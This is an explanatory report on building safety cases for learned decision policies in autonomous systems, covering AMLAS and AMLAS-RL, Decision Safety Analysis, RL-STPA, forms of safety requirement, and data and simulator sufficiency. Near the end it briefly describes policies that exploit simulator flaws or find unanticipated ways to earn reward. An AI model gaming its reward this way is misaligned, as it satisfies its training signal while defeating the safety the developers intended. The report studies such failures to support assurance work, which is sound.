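# Safety cases for learned decision policies

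## What is a safety case, and what is different about a component that chooses actions?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Organisations that run railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, often so that a regulator or an independent reviewer can decide whether the system may go into service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

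The argument is seldom a proof. Test results make a claim more probable, and a reader has to judge whether it is probable enough, so a poor safety case can look complete but be worth very little. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins also takes seriously the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's complaint that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion.

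Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that breaks a top claim into sub-claims until each rests on evidence. Hawkins's example is an insulin infusion pump. One branch of it, with an invented item of evidence at the bottom, reads:

- Claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Sub-claim: the design adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).
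- Evidence: a report of tests in which the pump cut off the flow before an overdose.

GSN calls the claims "goals" and the evidence a "solution". A "strategy" sits between the top two lines. Here, the strategy is to take the hazards in the pump's hazard log one at a time, so other claims at the same level cover high blood sugar and infection. Context notes specify the pump and define routine use and "adequately safe". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) treats such a diagram as an assertion that the sub-claims, if true, suffice to establish the claim above them. The reader has to decide whether that assertion is right.

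### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification. Developers of a learned component mostly replace that specification with examples, which makes the usual safety methods hard to apply. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's response, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera.

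At the end of each stage, engineers take an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the specifics, and fill in the blanks with the documents and results from that stage. Together, the completed patterns form the component's safety case.

The first step is scoping, in which the engineers start from the hazard, a car that drives through a stop sign, and work back to requirements for the detector. They need to know how many missed signs per thousand miles would be tolerable (a careful human driver is one yardstick), how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames will show each sign, and how far from a sign the car must be to brake comfortably on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each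 sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The pattern also records the assumption that the safety work on the whole car allocated the right requirements to the detector.

The requirements stage turns these into something a machine-learning team can measure, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect score. The detector draws a box around each thing it classifies as a sign and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the fraction of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real signs that it finds. Lowering the minimum confidence score finds more signs but usually lets in more false alarms. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the average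 of that figure, typically over types of object.

A single score that combines misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes is convenient, but it can hide a failure. A detector that never raises a false alarm and finds exactly 90% of the signs within 80 metres has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, yet it misses twice as many frames as the scoping stage allows. Paterson and colleagues say that the justification for the threshold must show that all three original requirements hold, but they describe checking that a box overlap poor enough to breach the 0.90 threshold also breaches the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that any breach of the 1.2-metre limit produces a failing score.

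A companion requirement covers robustness. The score must stay at 0.90 or above across these conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The table looks modest, but it allows 1,728 combinations.

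Next comes data. AMLAS names four properties that the data should have. Relevance means that they match the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is claimed to be safe. Accuracy concerns faithful measurement and labelling, balance the number of examples of each class, and completeness the coverage of the conditions just listed. The example has five data requirements:

| | Requirement | Property | How the example deals with it |
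|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Images represent what the car's own camera will see | Relevance | The car has a different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 | All signs shown are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so staff must remove those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 | Each box encloses the whole stop sign, hidden parts included | Accuracy | Trained staff draw the boxes, and random checks follow |
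| DR4 | Every sign in the Highway Code has equally many examples | Balance | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | Images cover each viable combination of conditions | Completeness | Heavy rain is too scarce, so the team adds synthetic images |

The images first collected fall short of DR2, DR4 and DR5, so the team has to address the gaps. Merging the wildlife signs changes the requirement, DR4, so that the data can satisfy it. The exercise is meant to let a reviewer see each compromise and object to it. The team also splits the data into three sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and a verification set collected independently of them.

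In the learning stage, the developers train many candidate models and log the reasons for their choices. Here they start from YOLO, a widely used object detector, and reuse a network from an autonomous truck. Several candidates pass the internal tests, and the developers keep one for which any candidate that misses fewer signs also raises more false alarms.

Verifiers then test the chosen model on images that its developers have not used and on deliberately difficult ones, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. They also artificially thicken the fog until the model's score drops below 0.90, which happens at 0.5 on the fog scale in the illustrative plot. If the car will never normally encounter fog that thick, the robustness claim stands.

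Deployment is the last stage. The engineers compress the model to run on the car's small computer by storing its internal numbers less precisely, so they rerun the verification on the car's hardware. They also plan monitoring for the life of the car, because the detector may start to fail its requirements, or the requirements may turn out to be wrong.

Almost all of this depends on a person being able to look at an image and write down the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues said they focused on "off-line supervised learning", meaning training on a fixed set of labelled examples. They thought that reinforcement learning might benefit too, particularly from the guidance on requirements and data. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning as further work. That same year, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues proposed an adaptation called AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety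 of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

### States, actions and policies

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop with four steps, which are sense, understand, decide and act. The stop-sign detector is a perception component that identifies what is in the world, so it belongs to the understanding step. McDermid and colleagues propose one safety analysis for errors in the system's world model and another for decisions that would be undesirable "even given a 'perfect' world model". The components that this report follows belong to the deciding step.

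For a ship that steers itself, the state is whatever matters for the next decision, such as the position and speed of the ship and of nearby vessels. An action is a rudder angle and an engine setting. A policy is a learned rule that maps the observed state, or the history of states, to an action. Researchers usually write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action and the sea together produce a new state, the policy chooses another action, and the resulting sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \ldots$ is a trajectory.

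Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a reward, a number $r_t$ that scores each step, and trains the policy to maximise the expected total over time:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \ldots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A high total reward does not by itself show that a policy is safe, because someone who rewards early arrival and penalises collisions has implicitly decided how much early arrival can make up for a collision.

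There are three common ways to obtain a policy, and a safety case has to defend something different for each. One is to run RL in a simulator, where the policy can try actions and make mistakes without hurting anyone. The safety case then has to defend the simulator's accuracy, because a policy that steers a ship, for example, has learned how the simulated ship turns but has not yet controlled a real one.

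Without a good simulator, as with sick patients, developers may turn to stored records. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines offline or "batch" reinforcement learning as learning a policy exclusively from existing historical data. The records show only what happened after the actions that were taken, not what would have followed a different action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore describes the key challenge as the shift between the learned policy and the behaviour that produced the data.

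Imitation learning needs no reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the training signal as the discrepancy between the policy's behaviour and an expert's demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers fit a model to recorded pairs of state and action, much as they would fit an image classifier. Imitation learning helps with skills that are hard to describe or to specify as a reward, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (*Physical AI*, 2026). Using the expert's action as the label also makes a policy look deceptively like a perception component.

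A learned system may not separate perception from decision-making. Santana notes that both RL and imitation learning can train a single model that maps raw sensor data to motor commands. Such a model may not produce an intermediate list of detected objects that someone could check.

### Four differences

An action often has no single correct label, unlike a perception output such as whether a stop sign is present. Two good doctors may give the same patient different doses, and a ship may pass behind another vessel or slow down and wait. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a perception task by its "ground truth", a function that gives the right output for every input, and counts any departure from it as a misperception. For most decisions nobody can write that function down. An expert's recorded action is a poor substitute, because a policy that acts differently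 may have done worse, just as well, or better. It is therefore hard to see what would serve as the equivalent of the 0.90 threshold for a decision policy.

Each action a policy takes also affects its next input. Standard learning theory assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, independently of what the model outputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose a policy trained to imitate an expert errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. One error can take it into a state that the expert never visited and the training data don't cover. In the worst case, a first error at step $t$ of a $T$-step run is followed by errors at all the remaining steps. Summing over $t$ gives roughly $\epsilon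 T^2/2$ expected errors, within the paper's bound of $\epsilon T^2$.

If a policy errs in one state per thousand and a run lasts 100 steps, treating the steps as independent gives an expected 0.1 errors per run, whereas the worst-case bound permits 10. Ross and colleagues show that the expected total error grows only in proportion to $T$ if the error rate is low in the states that the policy itself reaches and the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in those states. The policy acts, the expert marks what they would have done in the states it reached, and the developers retrain the policy on the enlarged data.

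It is less clear how often policies come near the worst case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning's errors grew strongly with the length of the run, but suggests that the main cause may be misspecification, where no policy available to the learner can match the expert. Earlier experiments on similar tasks without that mismatch had found little such growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that, in continuous control, errors can compound exponentially and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. In either case, a reviewer cannot tell from an error rate measured on recorded states how often the policy will err once it is choosing the actions.

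Harm may also come from a sequence in which no single step looks wrong. For example, a policy might raise a drug's infusion rate by 5% every hour. A nurse might accept any one of those increases, but after 24 hours the patient would be receiving more than three times the starting rate. A reviewer who samples individual state-action pairs could pass every one, which is why Imrie and colleagues want engineers to analyse sequences of steps.

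The remaining difference is that a requirement on a policy in full control is close to being a requirement on the whole ship, car or treatment. Other software sits between the stop-sign detector and the brakes. It receives many frames of each sign and can tolerate a few misses, so the engineers can translate "the car must stop" into a percentage of frames in which the detector must find the sign. A policy in full control has no such layer after it unless somebody adds one. A policy with less control, such as one that only steers while other software handles the speed, leaves some room for translation. The engineers could take the system's requirements as given in the detector's safety case and record that as an assumption, but for a policy in full control, much of the difficulty is in justifying that assumption.

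The difference between a perception component and one that chooses actions is partly one of degree. A wrong label causes harm only when the vehicle acts on it. Salay and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left, where a run of missed detections leads the software to treat the road as clear. They define hazards as patterns of misperception over a stretch of driving, and for each pattern they bound three probabilities: that the risky situation arises, that the pattern of errors occurs in it, and that a crash follows. They object to mean average precision because it counts harmless errors along with dangerous ones.

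They also warn that errors cluster. If a detector misses a car in 5% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects light in a way that defeats the detector, ten misses in a row may be almost as likely as one. So sequences matter for perception too, and a per-frame score can be misleading.

For perception, Salay and colleagues can break each dangerous sequence down into errors that a tester counts on individual labelled images, and those images can be reused to test the next version of the detector. A recorded voyage is a weaker test of a new steering policy, because once the policy would have turned the rudder differently, the rest of the recording shows a voyage it would not have made.

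## What should a learned policy be required to do?

Engineers who write safety requirements for a whole vehicle start with behaviour that an outside observer could see. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that might run into the vehicle in front. The safety requirement is that the car keeps enough distance to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The requirement doesn't mention the brakes because the design may not yet settle which parts of the car will maintain that distance. Engineers later use assumptions about braking and road friction to turn the requirement into a distance for each speed, and they divide the job among the car's subsystems. SACE, the University of York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, refers engineers to AMLAS for components that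 use machine learning.

When a policy has full control, its requirements overlap with those on the whole system because there is little to divide between the policy and the rest of the system. Imrie and colleagues also point out that the people who want a policy usually don't know how states and actions relate, since they are training the policy to learn this. They can still judge its behaviour over a whole run, which the system requirements already describe.

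The policy's requirements overlap less with the system's when the policy controls less. If the policy only steers a car, the engineers can split the requirement to stay in the lane between the policy and conventional software. The software must slow the car to 30 mph before a sharp bend, and the policy must keep it in the lane at any speed up to 30 mph. In Imrie and colleagues' simulated delivery vehicle, the policy controls everything, so they apply the system requirements to the policy unchanged.

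The requirements stage is still useful for marking requirements that conflict with the policy's goal, as Imrie and colleagues do. A policy that earns reward for reaching a destination may learn to cut close to obstacles, so the developers need to know that avoiding collisions could mean fewer successful trips. A requirement to arrive before the battery runs out doesn't conflict with the goal. Where there is a conflict, the developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or track violations separately and limit them.

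### Decision Safety Analysis

Carrying over the system requirements only helps if they are the right ones. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, point out that much work on autonomous decisions assumes that somebody already knows what safe behaviour is. Their method for finding out is Decision Safety Analysis. They tried it on small robots that they were developing to deliver packages in a three-storey university building, where a central system opens the doors and runs the lift. It has five steps:

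1. List the features of the environment that could affect a decision. One is a blind corner, which might be a wall or just a bag that somebody has left against a desk.
2. Find the points at which the robot must decide something, and list its options. It controls only its speed and direction, so at the corner it can carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. A flowchart separates these decisions from questions of fact, such as whether there is a blind corner ahead.
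3. Combine each option with the true state of the world and with the robot's "belief state", meaning what its world model contains.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination.
5. Find ways to mitigate the hazardous ones.

For a robot that is approaching a blind corner with a stationary object in its path, part of the result looks like this:

| Corner exists | Robot believes it does | Carry on | Slow down | Another route | Stop and wait |
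|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but for the wrong reason | Safe but inefficient |
| No | Yes | Safe, but suggests a planning bug | Safe, but suggests a planning bug | Safe, but suggests a planning bug | Possibly unsafe, because sudden |

The engineers write each hazardous combination in a fixed form that gives the task, the environment and the decision. For example, the robot is travelling to its destination (task), it is approaching a blind corner with an object in its path (environment), and it continues at its current speed (decision). To find possible causes, the engineers use HAZOP, a technique in which analysts apply guidewords such as "late" or "none" to each element of a design and ask what would happen. The engineers apply it only to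 the parts of the flowchart that could contribute to a hazardous outcome.

Six requirements address the blind corner. The robot must take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audible and visible warnings. It must identify the blind corners on its path and must not detect ones that don't exist. The building's control system must enforce lower speeds near blind corners, though it can only do this for corners formed by walls, not for those formed by bags.

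Only half of these requirements constrain the robot's decisions. Two concern what the robot knows, and an engineer can check them directly only if the robot has a readable world model. For a single network that turns camera images into wheel speeds, the "robot believes" column might be guesswork, though the rest of the table would still be useful.

Osborne and colleagues rate slowing down at the corner as still hazardous, so the speed limit reduces the risk without removing it. Whether 0.25 metres per second reduces it enough depends on factors such as the robot's size and brakes, and they leave setting such figures to later work.

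SACE makes much the same analysis part of the safety case for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to break each operating scenario into steps, find the decisions among them, and compare the options against the real and believed states of the world. They also ask how bad each outcome would be, since a robot that runs into someone might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones. Inaction counts as a decision, so it is a hazardous scenario if an insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar is rising but keeps the infusion rate the same. They leave the belief state out of the final wording of the hazardous scenarios because a mistaken belief is only a possible cause. This makes the scenarios easier to apply to a policy whose internal workings nobody can interpret. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the guidance on verification, so the guidance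 on decisions is largely unchanged from the first issue in 2022.

This works well for a pump that adjusts its rate once an hour. But a policy that sets two wheel speeds ten times a second has no obvious moment when it chooses "another route", so someone has to decide which stretches of its behaviour to analyse together.

### Analysing hazards by subtask

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy's behaviour into phases of a mission. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method, which treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken parts. An STPA analyst normally draws a diagram of what controls what, then looks for unsafe control actions. A trained network has no such diagram inside it, so Senczyszyn and colleagues train the policy on the whole mission but test it one subtask at a time.

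One example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The losses to prevent range from a death to a failed delivery. There are three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, it doesn't reach its destination, or it fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The constraints follow from these hazards. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

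They split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. STPA has a standard list of ways in which a control action can be unsafe, which for obstacle avoidance gives four possibilities:

- The drone does not avoid an obstacle.
- It takes avoiding action when nothing is there.
- It reacts too late.
- It does not react strongly enough.

To see which of these happen, and when, they flew the simulated drone past an obstacle in different winds:

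| Wind (metres per second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

A cluster of three trees in still air cut the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to evasive action that was too strong or too weak. They set an operating limit, judging the policy safe to deploy where obstacles don't vary in size and the wind is no more than 4.5 metres per second. They also identify a change to the training. The team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

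That operating limit looks generous. At 4.5 metres per second the drone failed one time in twenty. It also came within 0.25 metres of a single tree in still air according to the paper, but not according to the slides. If the paper is right, the policy broke one of its safety constraints in the easiest condition. The samples are also small, and even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

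The choice of subtasks leaves gaps too. Senczyszyn and colleagues identified the phases by studying successful flights, so there is no phase for recovering from an excessive manoeuvre, even though failing to recover is one of their three hazards. The obstacle test also starts the drone at a fixed distance from the tree. On a real delivery, the navigation phase would determine its speed and angle of approach.

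### Four forms of requirement

After engineers find a hazard, they must choose what kind of requirement to write. The table shows four ways to deal with the risk that a delivery robot hits somebody at a blind corner. The speed comes from Osborne and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Near a blind corner, the robot must not choose a speed above 0.25 metres per second. |
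| Trajectory property | When the robot comes within 2 metres of a blind corner, it must slow to 0.25 metres per second within 1 second and go no faster until it has passed the corner. |
| Bound on the probability of harm | The robot must hit a person on at most 1 delivery in 100,000. |
| Comparison | The robot must hit people no more often than human porters with trolleys do. |

A rule that forbids certain actions is the easiest requirement to check, because a tester needs only the current state and the proposed action. But the rule doesn't determine which permitted action the policy should take, and in some states every option may be bad. A car that detects a cyclist on a roundabout too late might have to choose between pulling out in front of the cyclist and braking so hard that the car behind hits it. Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up over many actions, such as when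 a policy raises a drug infusion by 5% every hour.

A limit on the whole trajectory can catch that. If the rate must not double within 24 hours, the fifteenth increase breaks the rule. Engineers can write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One attempt at the robot's requirement is:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(c \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,(v \le 0.25 \;\,\mathbf{U}\;\, p)\big)$$

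- $c$ is true while the robot is approaching a blind corner and is within 2 metres of it.
- $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second, so $v \le 0.25$ means that it is going no faster than the limit.
- $p$ is true once the robot has passed that corner.
- $\rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, so is the right side".
- $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means that what follows holds at every moment of the trajectory.
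- $\mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}$ ("finally") means that what follows becomes true at some moment between 0 and 1 second from now.
- $\mathbf{U}$ ("until") means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true.

The formula has two faults. The standard "until" also requires the right side to become true eventually, so a robot that stops permanently before the corner breaks the rule, although Osborne and colleagues count stopping as safe. And a robot that covers the 2 metres in less than a second satisfies the formula without slowing down, because $p$ becomes true before the second is up. Engineers can fix both faults by requiring the robot to be at the lower speed already when it comes within 2 metres, and by using a "weak until", which allows $p$ never to become true. Even a correct formula covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to describe, and this one does not specify what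 the robot should do if a child runs round the corner.

Because no policy is perfect, a requirement can set a bound on the probability of failure. Imrie and colleagues write theirs in a probabilistic version of temporal logic, and allow their simulated delivery vehicle to collide on at most 10% of missions. The meaning of such a bound depends on the mix of situations it covers. Suppose the drone made 90% of its flights in still air, where its success rate in the table is 100%, and 10% in a wind of 9 metres per second, where it is 55%. Its overall success rate would be 95.5%, so it would meet a 95% requirement while failing on almost half of its flights in the wind. Somebody must also justify the chosen bound. Hawkins and colleagues assume that a definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists and leave its justification to separate guidance.

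A safety requirement can compare the policy with a human instead of setting a number, but it must then specify which human. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. A comparison of averages can also hide a shift in who bears the risk. If a fleet of self-driving cars halved 90 collisions with other cars but doubled 10 collisions with cyclists, the total would still fall from 100 to 65. Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging the car in specific scenarios, which would expose the increased risk to cyclists.

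An existing controller is a more convenient reference than a human because engineers can run it and the policy through the same simulated situations. But showing that the policy is no worse than the old controller is only reassuring if there is good evidence that the old controller was safe.

### Why learn a policy if rules can define what is safe?

If experts can write down the safe action, a programmer can turn their rule into ordinary code, and nobody needs to train a policy. This objection is hard to answer for the robot at the blind corner. Once the robot has to slow down, give a warning and allow for the corner in its route, it has little left to learn, and ordinary code would be easier to check.

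The objection is weaker where experts know what is dangerous but not what is best. Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London work on the AI Clinician, an RL policy that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They say in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that doctors don't necessarily know the ideal dose for a given patient. Doctors do know that more fluid harms a patient who already has too much, and that leaving very low blood pressure untreated is dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician.

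The best fluid dose is uncertain. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recent trials support "equipoise" between generous and restrictive early use of fluids, meaning the evidence favours neither. Similarly, collision regulations at sea specify which ship must give way but not what rudder angle to use.

Rules can remove the actions that experts know to be bad, and the policy can choose among the rest. That choice can also affect safety, because two doses that the rules permit may give the patient different chances of survival. Reviewers have no rule to check the choice against, because if one existed, there would be no need to learn the policy. They have to rely instead on a bound on the probability of harm or a comparison with doctors.

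Festor and Komorowski don't claim that their rules make a policy safe in every situation. They compare them to stopping a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which makes the car safer but doesn't prevent every accident. Their method penalised extreme underdosing and overdosing in the reward, which discourages those actions but doesn't make them impossible.

### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

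A policy can meet every requirement on the list and still cause harm in a way nobody foresaw. Training adds to this risk, because a policy may find a way to earn reward that its developers did not anticipate. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

Osborne and colleagues have some evidence about whether their list of requirements is complete. Their analysis of the delivery robots produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and 3 for the building's control system. They then carried out a full HAZOP of every decision and every question of fact in the flowcharts. The HAZOP ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that their shorter method saves effort, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both analyses relied on the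 same flowcharts. If nobody had recorded that the building had glass doors, both could have missed the danger of a robot driving into one. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete description of the operating domain would hide critical interactions, but they don't try to show that their description is complete.

Two teams that worked separately, each from its own description of the building, would provide a better test. Suppose each team found 20 hazards, 16 of which were the same. The second team would have found 80% of the first team's hazards. If the teams were independent and every hazard were equally easy to spot, its 20 would also be about 80% of all the hazards. There would then be about 25 in total, of which the two teams together would have found 24. In practice some hazards are much harder to spot than others, and the estimate would be too low because both teams would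 be likely to miss the hardest ones.

In SACE, the safety case includes a claim that the engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios, and an argument to support it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review or further analysis, such as simulating the operating scenarios. A simulation may produce a situation that the reviewers didn't think of, but only if the simulator includes whatever causes it. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that RL-STPA is not guaranteed to find every way a loss could happen, and that their tests may miss rare cases.

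In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) study the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems. They identify extensions to conventional methods that together "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. Engineers should be equally modest about a list of requirements, because they can't show that it is complete. They can show how they searched for requirements, what the most recent searches added, and which parts of the operating domain they examined least.

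Engineers also need a way to add to the list of requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes a process in which engineers who discover a possible hazard while specifying or building the system report it to the systems engineers. The systems engineers may then add a requirement, in which case they have to revisit the validation of the requirements. With a learned policy, a new requirement may mean changing the reward and retraining. The new policy may then behave differently in situations that the old one handled safely, so the engineers can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

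## When is the data behind a policy sufficient?

The AMLAS argument pattern from Paterson and colleagues divides the claim that a component's data are sufficient into two sub-claims. Engineers claim that the data requirements are strong enough to make a safe model possible, and that the data they have generated meet those requirements. A reviewer can check both claims for the stop-sign detector before anybody trains a model, because the images already exist.

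For a policy, one item of data consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. For example, a ship is doing 12 knots with a ferry 800 metres ahead, the rudder turns 10 degrees, and ten seconds later both vessels are in new positions. The four properties that AMLAS requires of data still apply, but their meaning changes:

| Property | Stop-sign images | Data for a policy |
|---|---|---|
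| Relevance | The images resemble what the car's camera will see. | The states contain what the policy will observe in operation, with the same noise and delays, and the real system can carry out the same actions. |
| Accuracy | Each box is in the right place. | The next state is the one that would really have followed from that action. |
| Balance | Each type of sign has enough examples. | Rare but dangerous states have enough examples, with a range of actions in each. |
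| Completeness | The images cover each combination of rain, fog, glare and so on. | The data cover the states that the policy will reach and the actions that it might take there. |

Imrie and colleagues restate the properties in much this way for training in a simulator. Accuracy changes the most, because an RL policy learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from labels of the right action, so the simulator must get those consequences right. If a simulated ship turns faster than the real one, every turn in the data is wrong in the same direction, and spot checks like those on the stop-sign boxes would not reveal the error.

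### A training plan instead of a dataset

Since RL generates its data during training, Imrie and colleagues replace AMLAS's three datasets with three plans. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each run starts and ends, and how the developers track progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained policy. The verification plan is meant to find out when the policy fails. A separate team writes it, and the developers don't see it.

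In the delivery-vehicle example, the training plan places the vehicle, its destination, the obstacle and the unsafe zones at random, with every free position equally likely. A run ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or has taken 500 steps. This limit is twice the battery life of 250 steps so that the vehicle can explore more.

Random starting positions don't guarantee that the vehicle gains equal experience everywhere. Ross and colleagues write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits over a run. When the system is complex, developers can't calculate $d_\pi$, so they have to sample it by running the policy. In RL, every update to the policy changes $d_\pi$ and therefore the next batch of data, and the reward determines the direction of the update.

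The vehicle's reward includes a penalty of 10 for hitting the obstacle. If the developers raised this penalty to 1,000 to make the policy safer, the vehicle might soon learn to stay far away from the obstacle. The simulator would then produce less complete data, with few examples of how to move safely close to the obstacle, so the vehicle would have little experience to draw on if it later started a delivery right beside one.

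Engineers can't finish the argument about data before they start the argument about learning, because the reward affects the data properties. AMLAS-RL puts data requirements in its third stage and reward design in its fourth. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this effect but leave the overlap to future work.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, divides the problem differently in version 3 of its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. Its data objectives cover how the training environment responds to actions, including whether it delivers the reward correctly. Its performance objectives cover whether the reward encourages the right behaviour, and its algorithm objectives cover the choice of states and actions. This makes it clear where to document each problem, but changing the reward still changes the data. The club says its advice on reinforcement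 learning needs more work. The next edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same overall aims.

Until someone resolves the overlap, a cautious approach would be to make the data claim about one particular trained policy. The evidence would include a log of the states the finished policy visits, compared with the states it trained in. If the developers change the reward, they have to repeat the comparison.

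The training plan also has to deal with forgetting. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists exploration problems among typical RL errors, including how well the learner remembers actions with very bad effects. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a training method that explores new conditions and rehearses earlier ones. Removing either part significantly hurt performance on a simulated vehicle. The policy was safe in far fewer conditions without exploration. Without rehearsal, it became safe in nearly as many new conditions as with the full method, but stopped being safe in more of the old ones.

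### What would show that a simulator is accurate?

Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. That is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in the simulator, and they plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. For a real ship, the safety case would need a claim such as "in the states that this policy reaches, the simulator predicts the closest approach to another vessel to within 20 metres in 95% of runs". (The figures are invented.)

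The obvious way to check a simulator is to compare the real and simulated ships after the same commands. The comparison should last as long as the manoeuvres that matter. A simulator that overestimates the rate of turn by 0.1 degrees per second looks almost perfect after one second, but its heading is 6 degrees out after a minute.

The conditions in which the engineers compare the simulator with the real ship also matter. They may have measured the ship in calm water at moderate speeds, whereas RL will take the policy to any state that earns reward. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that the policy may learn to exploit limitations of the simulator, a form of reward hacking. For example, if the simulated ship loses less speed in a hard turn than the real one, the policy may learn to rely on hard turns. Engineers can check for this by running the trained policy on the real ship in an empty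 stretch of water, with simulated traffic.

The club also suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, as developers do with separate datasets in supervised learning, though it expects this to be expensive and the results to be hard to compare. Two simulators that use the same equations for the hull would share any error in those equations.

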